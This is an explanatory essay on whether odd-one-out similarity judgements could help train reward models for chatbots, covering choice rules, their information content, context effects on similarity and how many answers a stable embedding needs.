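# Odd-one-out questions as a way to learn human preferences for reward models

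## What an odd-one-out question is and where it could enter reward modelling

An odd-one-out question shows a person three items and asks which is least like the other two. Cognitive scientists use these questions, mostly with pictures or names of objects, to learn which things people regard as similar. In machine learning, a reward model gives an AI output, such as a chatbot's reply, a score meant to predict how much people prefer it. Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores. They usually build the reward model from people's answers to "which of these two is better?". Odd-one-out answers might also help build it, since any score depends on some view of how replies differ. They might also make its scores less accurate, since two replies can seem similar but differ greatly in quality.

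Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to get a deposit back from a landlord, and the chatbot drafts three replies. Reply A is a numbered list that tells the tenant to ask for a written account of the deductions and then go to the small claims court. Reply B gives the same advice in two warm paragraphs. Reply C is also a numbered list, but it advises the tenant to post the landlord's home address online until the money arrives. Someone asked to pick the odd one out could choose B because of its layout, or C because of what the tenant would end up doing. Both choices are reasonable, and neither is a judgement about which reply is best.

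For *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), researchers showed paid online workers photographs of three objects at a time and asked them to consider all three pairs, then choose the object least similar to the other two. This is equivalent to choosing the most similar pair. If the objects are A, B and C, then C's total similarity to the others equals the sum of all three pair similarities minus the similarity of A and B, so C's total is smallest exactly when A and B are the most similar pair. *VICE* (2022), which presents a method for analysing such answers, uses the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car.

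### Training a reward model on pairs

Researchers had already learned rewards from human comparisons on a small scale. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues extended the method to deep neural networks. They wanted simulated robots to do things that are hard to score with a formula, such as a backflip, so they showed people two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. People could also declare a tie or decline to compare. One network learned to assign scores that fit the answers, while another learned to control the robot to earn high scores. Contractors took three to five seconds per question, and the experiments with human answers required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

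The link between scores and answers is the Bradley-Terry rule, which dates from 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two items, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing.

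Training applies the rule in reverse, finding scores that fit the recorded answers. For each answer, the training program computes a penalty, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen item scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The program then adjusts the network to lower the average penalty. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is far better than the other.

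Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same procedure for chatbots. The developer takes a language model and adds a small final layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of a reply into a single number, the score. People compare two replies to the same prompt, and the developer trains the model on these comparisons using the penalty above. The developer then trains the chatbot to score well on the finished reward model, with a second penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. According to Lambert, most preference tuning of language models uses Bradley-Terry models of this kind.

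### From similarity to a predicted answer

Odd-one-out answers concern relations between items, so they need a different starting point. An embedding represents each item as a list of numbers, which is a point in a space where items that people judge alike are close together. An encoder is a trained function that computes the embedding for any item, including items nobody has judged. A study of 1,854 kinds of object can give each kind its own point without an encoder, but a reward model needs one because chatbots keep writing new replies.

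The similarity of two items, $s_{ij}$, is a number computed from their two points. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) it is the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Others use the cosine, which is the dot product after scaling both lists to length one. The choice rule then turns the three similarities into the probability of each answer:

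$$P(k \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_{ik}} + e^{s_{jk}}}$$

Item k is likely to be the odd one out when the other two, i and j, are similar. If the three replies to the tenant have similarities of 2 for A and B, 1 for A and C, and 0 for B and C, the rule gives a 67% chance that a person picks C as the odd one out, 24% for B and 9% for A.

The formula has the same form as Bradley-Terry, except that it assigns a strength to each pair of items rather than to each item. Christiano and colleagues describe Bradley-Terry as a case of the Luce-Shepard choice rule, under which the chance of choosing an option is its exponentiated strength divided by the sum of the exponentiated strengths of all options. The odd-one-out rule also fits that description.

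Researchers vary the amount of chance in the rule. *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (2026) used cosines and fitted a separate "temperature" for each participant. The rule divides the similarities by this number before taking the exponential, so a lower temperature makes the answers follow the similarities more closely. With cosines of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the most similar pair has a 47% chance of being chosen under the plain rule and a 98% chance at a temperature of 0.1. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment* simulated 20 million answers from a neural network without any chance, always choosing the pair with the largest dot product.

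People only name the odd one out, so the analyst has to infer the similarity values from their answers. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) describes how the VICE method does this, by adjusting the points step by step until they account for the recorded answers. But an odd-one-out question is easier to answer than a rating scale. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) points out that a rating scale only works if different people read it in the same way and can tell *how* similar two things seem to them. An odd-one-out question doesn't require either of these.

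The rule makes the strong assumption that the similarity of two items is one fixed number. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 against treating similarity as distance in a space, because people's judgements of it are asymmetric and depend on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) builds on that argument by posing odd-one-out questions with an additional context image. The same problem can arise with chatbot replies. A and B look nearly identical beside C, but they would look less alike beside a fourth reply that was also lawful and polite.

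### Four kinds of question

An odd-one-out question is easy to confuse with its neighbours, some of which also involve three items.

| Question | As put to a person about the tenant's replies | Possible answers | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out question | Which of A, B and C is least like the other two? | 3 | likeness |
| Anchored triplet | Is A more like B or more like C? | 2 | likeness |
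| Ranking of three | Put A, B and C in order, best first. | 6 | merit |
| Pairwise preference | Which is better, A or B? | 2 | merit |

An anchored triplet fixes one item, A, as the reference and leaves out the pair B and C. Without that pair, the odd-one-out rule gives $\sigma(s_{AB} - s_{AC})$ as the probability that a person finds A more similar to B than to C. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with similarities in place of scores.

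For rankings, Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on the subject, gives the Plackett-Luce rule, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best of the three, then the better of the remaining two. The probability of the order A, B, C is

$$\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + e^{r_C}} \times \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B} + e^{r_C}}$$

and with only two items it reduces to Bradley-Terry. A ranking of three therefore contains three pairwise preferences. An odd-one-out answer about the same replies contains none.

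In papers on language models, a "preference triplet" usually means a prompt with a chosen and a rejected reply, so only two of the three items are replies and the person has made an ordinary pairwise comparison. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) uses "triplet" in this way, and the "prompt-chosen-rejected trios" in *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, have the same structure. A search for "triplets" and "reward model" will therefore find a lot about pairwise comparisons and very little about likeness.

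### Likeness and merit

Perceptual judgements are about how alike things look, sound or read, while normative judgements are about what is better, acceptable or right. Pairwise preferences are meant to capture normative judgements, but odd-one-out questions appear to capture perceptual ones.

In practice the two overlap. The person who picked C in the tenant example may have done so because C recommends something wrong, in which case a normative judgement decided a question about likeness. People go by more than appearance even when they compare photographs of everyday objects. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) treats the best-known collection of odd-one-out answers as reflecting a mixture of perceptual and conceptual properties rather than as a pure measure of visual similarity.

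Preference data is impure in the opposite way. When people choose the "better" of two replies, length and formatting sway them, and reward models learn the same bias. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, also argue that preferences and values are different things. A human value often means a moral or ethical principle, which the technical literature does not define well, while a recorded preference may reflect a person's sense of what is normal, or of duty, or of the law. They use the term "reward models of preference" to avoid claiming that the models represent human values accurately. So it would be unfair to require that odd-one-out answers reflect only values, since pairwise preferences don't either.

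*Aligned Machine* (2026) recounts how extensions of the classical theory of comparative judgement separated impersonal judgement from personal preference but kept the same comparative mechanism for both. If one formula describes both, a good statistical fit is no evidence that people were judging merit rather than expressing a preference. To find out, researchers have to examine the question people answered and check the result against normative judgements collected separately.

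### Where the answers could enter

Most reward models have two parts. An encoder φ turns a prompt x and a reply y into a list of features, and a score head g turns the features into the reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) writes this as $r(x, y) = g(\phi(x, y))$. Odd-one-out answers could train the encoder to place replies that people regard as alike close together, and pairwise preferences could then train the score head. Researchers have tried this two-step training with robot movements.

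The choice of features matters a good deal. Oprea and Bâra tested ten language models as reward models on a public set of human preferences about chatbot replies. With text alone, all ten scored below 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they added four features (reply length, signs of refusal, toxicity, and similarity between prompt and reply), the best model reached 0.84. This supports the general idea of supplying features from outside the preference data, but because they picked the features by hand, it doesn't show whether answers about likeness would yield useful ones.

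Dong and colleagues give an example of how a bad encoder limits a reward model. People prefer one reply to another two times out of three, but the encoder gives both replies the same features. Both then get the same reward, so the model predicts even odds whatever the score head does. A similar problem could arise in the tenant example. If enough people choose the odd one out by layout, the encoder could give A and C, both numbered lists, nearly the same features, and a simple score head would struggle to prefer the reply about going to court to the one about harassment.

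A finer encoder isn't always better, though. Suppose the same example has a third reply, and people prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each time by two to one. No set of scores can reproduce those preferences, and an encoder that tells all three replies apart leaves the reward model with the whole conflict. On three real preference datasets, Dong and colleagues often got the lowest total error from an embedding of intermediate size. So some distinctions are worth dropping, and likeness answers could conceivably help identify which, although Dong and colleagues did not test them for that purpose.

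The more ambitious use would be to replace preference data altogether and compute the reward from the embedding, for instance by scoring a reply on how close it is to replies that someone has already approved. Similarity judgements alone don't show which replies are better, so people would still have to judge some replies as good or bad, even if only a few.

The mathematics of reward models does not require pairs. One of the first language-model reward models, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), learned from people's choice among four replies, and developers moved to pairs afterwards. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law" and lists thumbs up or down, labels on single words or passages, and written critiques as alternatives, but not odd-one-out questions. A small search on 4 December 2026, with four queries to a preprint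 archive and one to the wider web, found no language-model reward model trained on odd-one-out answers. Five queries can easily miss a paper, and they would certainly miss unpublished work at a company. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts collecting preference data among the most opaque parts of the process.

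## What one answer tells a reward model and what it leaves out

### Two inequalities and at most 1.58 bits

Suppose someone looks at items i, j and k and picks k as the odd one out. That person finds i and j the most similar pair, so

$$s_{ij} > s_{ik} \quad \text{and} \quad s_{ij} > s_{jk}$$

The answer doesn't determine whether k is closer to i or to j. Ignoring ties, the three similarities can be ordered in six ways, and one answer narrows these to two. Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2025), in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments*, use the same two inequalities to turn each odd-one-out answer into two anchored triplets, one with i as the reference and one with j, but none with k.

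A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information when both answers were equally likely beforehand, so a pairwise preference carries at most 1 bit. An odd-one-out answer has three possibilities and carries at most log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits. A ranking of three items has six possible orders and carries at most log₂(6), or about 2.58 bits.

Real answers carry less information because people disagree. According to *Human alignment of neural network representations*, no model could predict more than about 67% of people's odd-one-out answers about object photographs. How much less information an answer carries depends on how the disagreement is spread across questions. If every question drew a 67% majority, with the other answers split evenly, each answer would carry 0.34 bits. If people were unanimous on a third of the questions and split evenly between two answers on the rest, the average would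 be 0.92 bits. Disagreement also reduces the information in pairwise preferences. When one reply scores one point higher than the other, so that 73% of people prefer it, an answer carries 0.16 bits.

An odd-one-out answer may well carry more information than a choice between two items, but all 1.58 bits are about which items are alike rather than which one the person prefers.

### If people judged by value alone

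The most favourable case for reward modelling is one where people compare replies by a single reward r and ignore everything else. Similarity is then minus the distance between rewards:

$$s_{ij} = -|r_i - r_j|$$

Even here, a developer can't tell from the answers which end of the scale is good, no matter how many they collect. If every r changes to −r, the distances stay the same, and so do the probabilities of all the answers. For example, three replies worth 0, 2 and 5 give the same answer probabilities as replies worth 0, −2 and −5.

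The developer needs at least one pairwise preference to tell which end of the scale is better. The developer should ask about two replies from opposite ends, where people are least likely to pick the worse one by mistake. One reliable preference is enough only because this scale has a single dimension.

The same assumption has a consequence that researchers can test. Call the replies 1, 2 and 3 in order of reward, with a gap of a between the first two and b between the last two. The odd-one-out rule then gives

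$$P(1 \text{ odd}) : P(2 \text{ odd}) : P(3 \text{ odd}) = e^{-b} : e^{-(a+b)} : e^{-a}$$

The middle reply is always the least likely to be picked as the odd one out. Without noise, nobody picks it, because the two extremes are never the most similar pair. With noise and one-point gaps between neighbouring replies, people pick the middle reply 16% of the time and each extreme 42% of the time. The middle reply would still come last without the exponentials, under any rule that favours more similar pairs.

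To run the test, a researcher would rank some replies by ordinary pairwise preferences, ask odd-one-out questions about the same replies, and count how often people pick the middle one. If the middle reply isn't the least popular choice, people are not judging by that value scale alone. The test needs many answers when the replies are close in value, because with gaps of 0.1 the middle reply's share is 31%, barely below a third. The test also assumes that people rank the replies the same way. If they don't, the pooled answers could fail the test even if each person judges purely by value.

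### A correct reply can be the odd one

A patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin might ask a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. Reply A says, correctly but curtly, that it isn't, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. Reply B gives the same warning warmly and suggests asking a pharmacist about alternatives. Reply C is just as warm but says a few tablets will do no harm.

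Suppose people notice two features, correctness and style, and give correctness a weight of 1 and style a weight of 2. The squared distance between two replies is the sum of the weights of the features on which they differ. A and B differ only in style, so their squared distance is 2. B and C differ only in correctness, which makes 1, and A and C differ in both, which makes 3. With similarity equal to minus the squared distance, the choice rule gives these chances:

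| Odd one out | Pair left over | If style counts double | If correctness counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct and curt | B and C | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| B, correct and warm | A and C | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| C, wrong and warm | A and B | 0.24 | 0.67 |

When style counts twice as much as substance, two in three people pick a correct reply as the odd one out, which leaves the dangerous reply paired with the best one. Swapping the weights swaps the results for A and C. A developer who sees only the answers can't tell whether a reply often picked as the odd one out differs in substance or in style.

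The middle-item test would detect this. Most people would presumably rank B first, A second and C last, so A should be the reply they least often pick as odd. But they pick A 67% of the time in one case and 24% in the other, while they pick B 9% of the time in both. The answers fail the test even when people give correctness twice the weight of style, because they are still using two features.

The ranking has to come from separate preferences, though. These odd-one-out answers alone fit a single scale perfectly, with A at 0, B at 2 and C at 3, but that scale runs from curt truth to friendly error, so nobody would want to use it as a reward.

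Even when three replies have the same tone, the odd one out isn't necessarily the worst. If a correct reply is worth 3 points and a wrong one 0, people pick the correct reply as odd 91% of the time when the other two are wrong. They pick the wrong reply just as often when the other two are correct. If a chatbot is prone to a particular mistake, several of its drafts will contain it, and the correct draft will stand out.

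### When the third item changes the comparison

The calculation above kept the weights fixed, but people may weigh features differently depending on what else they are looking at. Fixed similarities can still explain some choices that seem to show this. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* gives the example of tomato and milk, which people might pair if the third object is a table but perhaps not if it is wine. Here, milk is more like a tomato than a table is, and more like wine than like a tomato.

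The more troublesome claim is that the third item changes how similar the other two are. In *Features of Similarity*, the 1977 paper that objected to treating similarity as distance, Tversky argued that a feature counts for more when it helps sort the items on show into groups. Being real doesn't help sort a set of actual animals, since all of them are real, but it does help once the set includes a mermaid or a phoenix. He called this the diagnosticity hypothesis.

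He tested it with drawings of faces. People saw a neutral face and chose the most similar of three others. One was frowning, one was smiling, and the third varied. When the third face was smiling, 44% chose the original frowning face and 42% the original smiling one. When it was frowning, 12% chose the original frowning face and 80% the smiling one. A test with countries gave a similar result. Asked which country was most like Austria, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary when the third option was Poland. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary. Across 20 such sets, the average shift was 9 percentage points.

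The psychologist Douglas Medin and colleagues later offered a more mundane explanation. Suppose half of all people think a neutral face resembles a frown and half think it resembles a smile. If the options include two frowning faces, the first group splits its votes between them, so each frowning face gets fewer votes even though nobody has changed their mind about which faces look alike. Asking people to rank the options avoids this, because the researcher can check whether they place the original frowning face above the original smiling one.

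*Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle* (Evers and Lakens, 2014) did this in four preregistered studies, two with faces and two with countries. When people simply chose, the pooled shift was in Tversky's direction but smaller than his, at 0.23 standard deviations. When people ranked, it was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.25. In the rankings, one of the face studies still showed a shift of 17.5 percentage points, and the other three studies showed no clear effect. Tversky's figures therefore look like poor evidence of how much a third item changes similarity. People in his experiments also saw four items, one more than in an odd-one-out question.

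Other evidence of context effects is harder to explain by split votes. In *Similarity in Context*, Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997) found reliable cases where people judged a target more similar to A than to B, to B than to C, and to C than to A. Fixed similarities can't produce that pattern, because if the target is more similar to A than to B, and to B than to C, it must be more similar to A than to C.

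The wording of the question may matter too. If similarities are fixed, choosing the most similar pair is the same as choosing the odd item. But Tversky found that people give more weight to shared features when judging similarity and to distinctive features when judging difference. In one group, 67% said West and East Germany were more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal were, while in another group, 70% said the two Germanys were more different from each other. People asked which two replies belong together might therefore answer differently from people asked which one differs most, although Tversky compared pairs of countries and did not try this with three items.

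*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* built context into the choice rule. The model uses a context image to compute a matrix $A_c$, which reweights the features before the model compares images i and j:

$$s_{ij|c} = x_i^{\top} A_c\, x_j$$

In one example, the three images are a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. A model without context pairs the two vehicles and leaves out the dog. Given a picture of a deer as context, the new model pairs the dog with the horse and leaves out the canoe, as humans did. For one widely used type of image encoder, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 68.5%.

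The human answers behind that figure came from a different task. People saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. The researchers then combined those two with each rejected image to make odd-one-out questions, and used the central image as the context. The model without context never received the image people had used for comparison, so supplying it unsurprisingly helped. The gain doesn't show how much the third item in an ordinary odd-one-out question matters.

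Context affects judgments of preference as well as judgments of likeness. Trueblood (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, reports that three context effects known from studies of preference also appeared in a single perceptual task. A question about two replies at least avoids the influence of a third reply shown beside them.

### Do the answers fit a fixed geometry?

Whether answers fit a geometry depends on how restrictive the geometry is. If all the pair similarities can be put in one consistent order, some set of distances will always reproduce it. For example, three points can't be separated by distances of 1, 1 and 5, because the direct route between two of them would be longer than the detour through the third. Adding 10 to each distance gives 11, 11 and 15, which are possible and stand in the same order. Researchers therefore learn very little from this kind of fit. It is more useful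 to test whether the answers fit something restrictive, such as a line, a tree or a map with few dimensions.

Victor and colleagues devised tests that use only the order of the distances. Their tree test also covers the single value scale, because a line is a tree that doesn't fork. On a tree, the distance between two items is the length of the path along the branches. No tree can fit four items A, B, C and D if C is the item farthest from A and, among B, C and D, the two farthest apart are B and D.

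A fourth medical reply, D, which is wrong and curt, shows how this works. If style counts double, the squared distance from A is 2 to B, 1 to D and 3 to C, so C is the farthest from A. Among B, C and D, the largest squared distance is 3, between B and D. These distances rule out a tree and therefore any single scale, although A, B and C alone fit one perfectly. A two-dimensional map with one axis for correctness and one for style fits all four replies.

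Victor and colleagues applied the test to real judgments of brightness. Three people, one of them an author, each answered 4,480 questions about grey discs with a black or white ring around them, picking the disc whose brightness was the odd one out. The answers were consistent with a single scale when the discs had the same kind of ring, but results varied from person to person when the rings were mixed. The test's index is 0 for full agreement with a tree and about −0.41 with no data. On the mixed sets, one participant scored between −0.26 and −0.17, and another between −0.08 and −0.03. So even a quality as simple as brightness may not lie on one scale for everybody once the surroundings vary.

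These tests can rule out a geometry more easily than establish one. Passing on every set of four items doesn't guarantee that one tree fits the whole collection, and small departures go unnoticed. The researcher also needs several answers to each question, since the test depends on which answer is more common.

Odd-one-out questions about three items can't detect asymmetry in people's sense of likeness. Victor and colleagues test for asymmetry by looking for a cycle in which people find x closer to y than to z, y closer to z than to x, and z closer to x than to y. In odd-one-out answers, this cycle would require people to pick z as odd more often than y, x more often than z, and y more often than x, which is impossible. Victor and colleagues' brightness answers passed the symmetry test, but any odd-one-out answers about three items would fit a symmetric distance, even those from people whose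 sense of likeness is asymmetric.

Predicting held-out answers is another check. For *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), people answered anchored triplets about 30 words, half of them reptiles and half tools. The researchers fitted a three-dimensional map to 90% of the answers, and it predicted the rest with 75% accuracy, which matched the average agreement between people. That is a good result for a fixed geometry, but it doesn't prove that no model could do better. If two people give the same answer 75% of the time, a model that always predicted the majority's choice could score as high as 85%. Reptiles and tools are also an easy case, because one obvious distinction dominates the rest.

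### Features first, preferences afterwards

Even if most of these objections are right, odd-one-out answers could still train the encoder, while pairwise preferences train the score head.

This reply works for the sign problem. Suppose the encoder has learned correctness and warmth as two separate features, and the score head gives each a weight. Preferring B to C shows that correctness is good, preferring B to A shows that warmth is good, and preferring A to C shows that correctness matters more. These three preferences, if reliable, are enough to rank all four medical replies. The lone good reply is no longer a problem, because nobody is using oddness as a score.

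The score head can also correct for moderately wrong weights. If style counts double in the odd-one-out answers, the encoder places B and C closer together than A and B, but it still separates B from C. Correction is harder when people hardly use a feature. If correctness had a weight of 0.01, B and C would be only 0.1 apart in the embedding, and the score head would have to multiply that gap by 30 to give B a three-point lead, which would magnify any encoder errors by the same factor. At a weight of zero the gap disappears, and only retraining the encoder would bring it back. One possible remedy is to tell people which aspect to compare.

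A developer could instead train the encoder and the score head together on preferences alone, but Dong and colleagues show that this isn't guaranteed to find the best balance between an encoder that is too coarse and one that is too fine, so other training data for the encoder is worth considering. Odd-one-out answers are a good source only if people looking at three replies notice the differences that will later decide which one they prefer.

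## How many answers a stable map needs: theory and simulation

A developer training an encoder on odd-one-out answers has to decide how many to collect. "Enough" can mean that the embedding predicts new answers well, that its points barely move when the analyst resamples the answers and refits the embedding, or that a different group of people would produce the same embedding. An embedding can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

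Ellenberg and Jain (2019), in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding*, give an example where a map predicts every answer correctly but its points can still move. The items lie on a line, half of them near 0 and half near 1. If the second group moves to around 1,001, no anchored triplet changes its answer, because every item is still closer to its own group and the order within each group stays the same. Even with every possible answer and no errors, we couldn't tell whether the groups are 1 unit apart or 1,001. With chatbot replies, the groups might be lawful and unlawful advice, and the answers wouldn't show how far apart they are.

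Without such gaps, the answers determine the points' positions more precisely. For 100 evenly spaced items on a line, Ellenberg and Jain's bound limits the error in any item's position to about 9% of the line's length, once the analyst has all the comparisons and has matched the scale and direction. This is a worst-case bound, so the actual error may be much smaller.

### The d n log n bound

Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, prove that the number of anchored triplets needed to predict new answers well grows no faster than d n log n, where n is the number of items and d the number of dimensions. They assume that the items are points in a bounded region of d-dimensional space and that people tend to pick the closer item. They also assume that the researcher draws questions uniformly at random from all possible ones and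 that errors in different answers are independent.

With m answers, the average penalty on new questions exceeds that of the true embedding by at most about

$$34\,L\gamma\,\sqrt{\frac{d\,n\log n}{m}}$$

plus a smaller term that doesn't depend on n or d. Here γ limits how far the points lie from the centre, and L limits how steeply the penalty can change. Because of the square root, it takes four times as many answers to halve the bound.

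The constant in the formula is too large for it to be useful in deciding how many answers to collect. With the logistic penalty from reward-model training and all points within one unit of the centre, Lγ is 1. Collecting exactly d n log n answers then gives a bound of 34, although a model that predicts even odds on every question has a penalty of only 0.69. The formula's growth rate is still useful. Going from 100 items to 200 multiplies the number of answers needed by about 2.3, whereas the number of possible questions rises about eightfold.

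Deducing every answer takes at least a constant times n log n comparisons, where the constant depends only on d, according to a 2011 counting argument by Jamieson and Nowak that Arias-Castro (2015) reports in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*. For example, 100 items on a line have 100!/2 possible orders, if an order and its reverse count as one. In the worst case, a yes-or-no answer rules out no more than half of the remaining orders, so finding the right one can take 524 answers, even if nobody makes a mistake. Approximating the positions of ever more densely packed items takes fewer comparisons. Arias-Castro shows that any number growing faster than n is enough, provided the answers are exact and the questions are well chosen.

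Recovering the embedding is harder than predicting answers. Answers to anchored triplets depend only on differences between squared distances, so adding the same amount to every squared distance doesn't affect them. Jain and colleagues prove that when n is greater than d + 2, only one such amount yields distances that fit into d dimensions, so the differences determine the embedding, apart from shifts, rotations and reflections. But to learn the size of the differences, the analyst has to know the exact formula connecting them to how often people disagree. Jain and colleagues also prove that the estimate reaches the true embedding only in the limit of infinitely many answers.

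Disagreement is therefore useful, since a 95% majority indicates a larger difference than a 73% one. But it does little to show how far apart two distant groups are. Under the logistic formula, a gap of three units between tight groups produces 99.99% agreement, so in practice nobody could distinguish it from a gap of a thousand.

### A starting budget

Researchers choose the actual number of comparisons from experience. Haghiri, Wichmann and von Luxburg (2019), in *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding*, advise psychophysicists, who study how physical stimuli relate to sensations, to start with one to two times d n log n anchored triplets and collect more if the error keeps falling. For 100 items in three dimensions, that is about 2,000 to 4,000 comparisons with the base-2 logarithms they use, or about 1,400 to 2,800 with natural logarithms. Either base is consistent with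 the theory, which doesn't specify the constant. Both ranges are a small fraction of the 161,700 possible odd-one-out questions about 100 items, or the 485,100 possible anchored triplets.

Assuming that a few dimensions are enough reduces the number of comparisons needed. Haghiri and colleagues estimate that an older method, which needs the complete order of all the distances between items, takes about 12,570 comparisons for 50 items. With two dimensions, their rule gives about 570.

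Each odd-one-out answer supplies two anchored comparisons, but 700 odd-one-out questions are not quite equivalent to 1,400 separate anchored triplets. Both comparisons come from a single choice, so one careless click can make both wrong. Two separate anchored triplets can carry 2 bits, while an odd-one-out answer carries at most 1.58, so by this measure it takes nearly 900 odd-one-out questions to match 1,400 triplets. The derived comparisons also break the assumption of random sampling. The item picked as odd never serves as the reference, so a reply that nearly everyone finds odd would hardly ever be the reference. It is safest to fit the odd-one-out rule to the original answers and to use d n log n only as a rough guide.

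Researchers still use the rule. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 language models anchored triplets about 128 everyday concepts. They took the number of dimensions, 30, from an existing embedding of human answers and calculated a minimum of about 26,900 answers. They collected 35,000 from each model and held back a fifth to check the fit, which left 28,000, just above the minimum. A developer starting with chatbot replies would have to guess the number of dimensions, and guessing 30 instead of 3 would make the minimum number of answers ten times larger.

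### Simulations, a laboratory and a crowd

Haghiri, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison-Based Framework for Psychophysics*, tested the growth rate by simulation. They placed n points at random in a three-dimensional cube, gave several algorithms 3n log₂ n comparisons, and reversed 10% of the answers. The algorithms that fitted an embedding stayed about as accurate as n grew to 300, consistent with the bound. Algorithms that ranked the distances without assuming any geometry did poorly with so few answers but well with n times as many.

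The number of answers needed rises quickly with noise. An anchored answer carries 0.53 bits if it is wrong 10% of the time but only 0.12 bits if it is wrong 30% of the time, so getting the same information takes more than four times as many of the noisier answers.

The same researchers then distorted a landscape photograph in 100 ways, using three settings, and asked people which of two versions looked more like a third. Eight people in a laboratory answered at least 6,000 questions each, over several sessions. Online workers each did a single session of 2,000 or 2,500 questions. The researchers discarded 7 of the 60 online sessions because the workers got more than a fifth of the deliberately obvious questions wrong. For the remaining sessions, the embeddings predicted answers about 5 percent less accurately than in the laboratory, and accuracy varied more from person to person.

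To estimate the noise ceiling, the researchers had three laboratory participants answer the same 2,000 questions three times. Individual answers matched the majority of the three 89% to 91% of the time, so the researchers put the ceiling at about 90%. This may be too high, because each answer counts toward the majority it is compared with. The true ceiling would be close to 90% if every question were equally hard, but only about 80% if people were certain about some questions and guessed on the others. But 80% seems too low, since the best embeddings in *Estimation of perceptual scales* correctly predicted about 85% of held-out answers for the same images. More answers could have raised their accuracy by about five percentage points at most.

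People also agreed with one another. An embedding fitted to one laboratory participant's answers predicted another's almost as well as the first participant's own. Pooling four sessions, or 8,000 answers, raised accuracy by about 5 percent, and further sessions added nothing. That total is about four times d n log₂ n for three dimensions, so the rule of thumb is a starting point, and collecting more answers can still help. However, distortions of a landscape are a favourable case, because people who see blur in the same way may still disagree about which pieces of advice are alike, particularly if they disagree about what is right.

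### Too few dimensions, or too many

Two dimensions predicted the answers best, although the three settings suggested a three-dimensional embedding. Haghiri and colleagues suspect that the settings interact. One dimension was clearly too few. In *Estimation of perceptual scales*, a method limited to a single scale mispredicted more than a quarter of the held-out answers, compared with about 15% for the best embeddings.

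Adding dimensions always makes it easier to fit the answers already collected, so a good fit to them doesn't show how many dimensions to use. Haghiri and colleagues recommend trying one to ten dimensions and keeping the smallest number that predicts held-out answers acceptably.

This advice carries a risk for a reward model. Suppose a feature such as a dangerous error in a medical reply decides only 2% of the questions. An embedding that lacked this feature would still guess half of those correctly, so it would lose only one percentage point of accuracy. With 250 held-out answers and 85% accuracy, chance alone moves the result by more than two points, so the developer would probably not notice the missing dimension. More test answers would help, as would a separate test with questions about that feature.

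### Measuring uncertainty

Accuracy on held-out answers doesn't show which parts of an embedding are reliable. Lohaus, Hennig and von Luxburg (2019), in *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings*, estimate this in two ways. For the first, a bootstrap, they fitted an embedding to each of 20 random subsets containing 40% of the answers, then rotated and rescaled the embeddings to line them up. The second, a Bayesian method, combines a rough assumption about where points lie with the choice rule and draws many embeddings that are plausible given the answers.

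Either way, the analyst obtains an average distance $\bar\rho$ and a standard deviation σ for each pair of items. The estimated probability that A is closer to B than to C is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\bar\rho_{AC} - \bar\rho_{AB}}{\sigma_{AC} + \sigma_{AB}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If B is 1.0 away on average and C 1.4, with standard deviations of 0.2, the probability is 84%. If the standard deviations double, it drops to 69%. An analyst can also set a threshold and decline to predict any answer below it, which lowers the error rate but leaves more questions unanswered.

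When Lohaus and colleagues simulated 50 points in two dimensions, both kinds of uncertainty estimate rose towards the level of a coin flip as they added noise, and fell along with the actual error as they added answers. With noise-free answers, the estimates indicated that there were enough after about ten times d n log n answers. The bootstrap also helped choose the number of dimensions. On images of handwritten digits reduced to three dimensions, average uncertainty was lowest at three, while the fit to the training answers kept improving with more dimensions.

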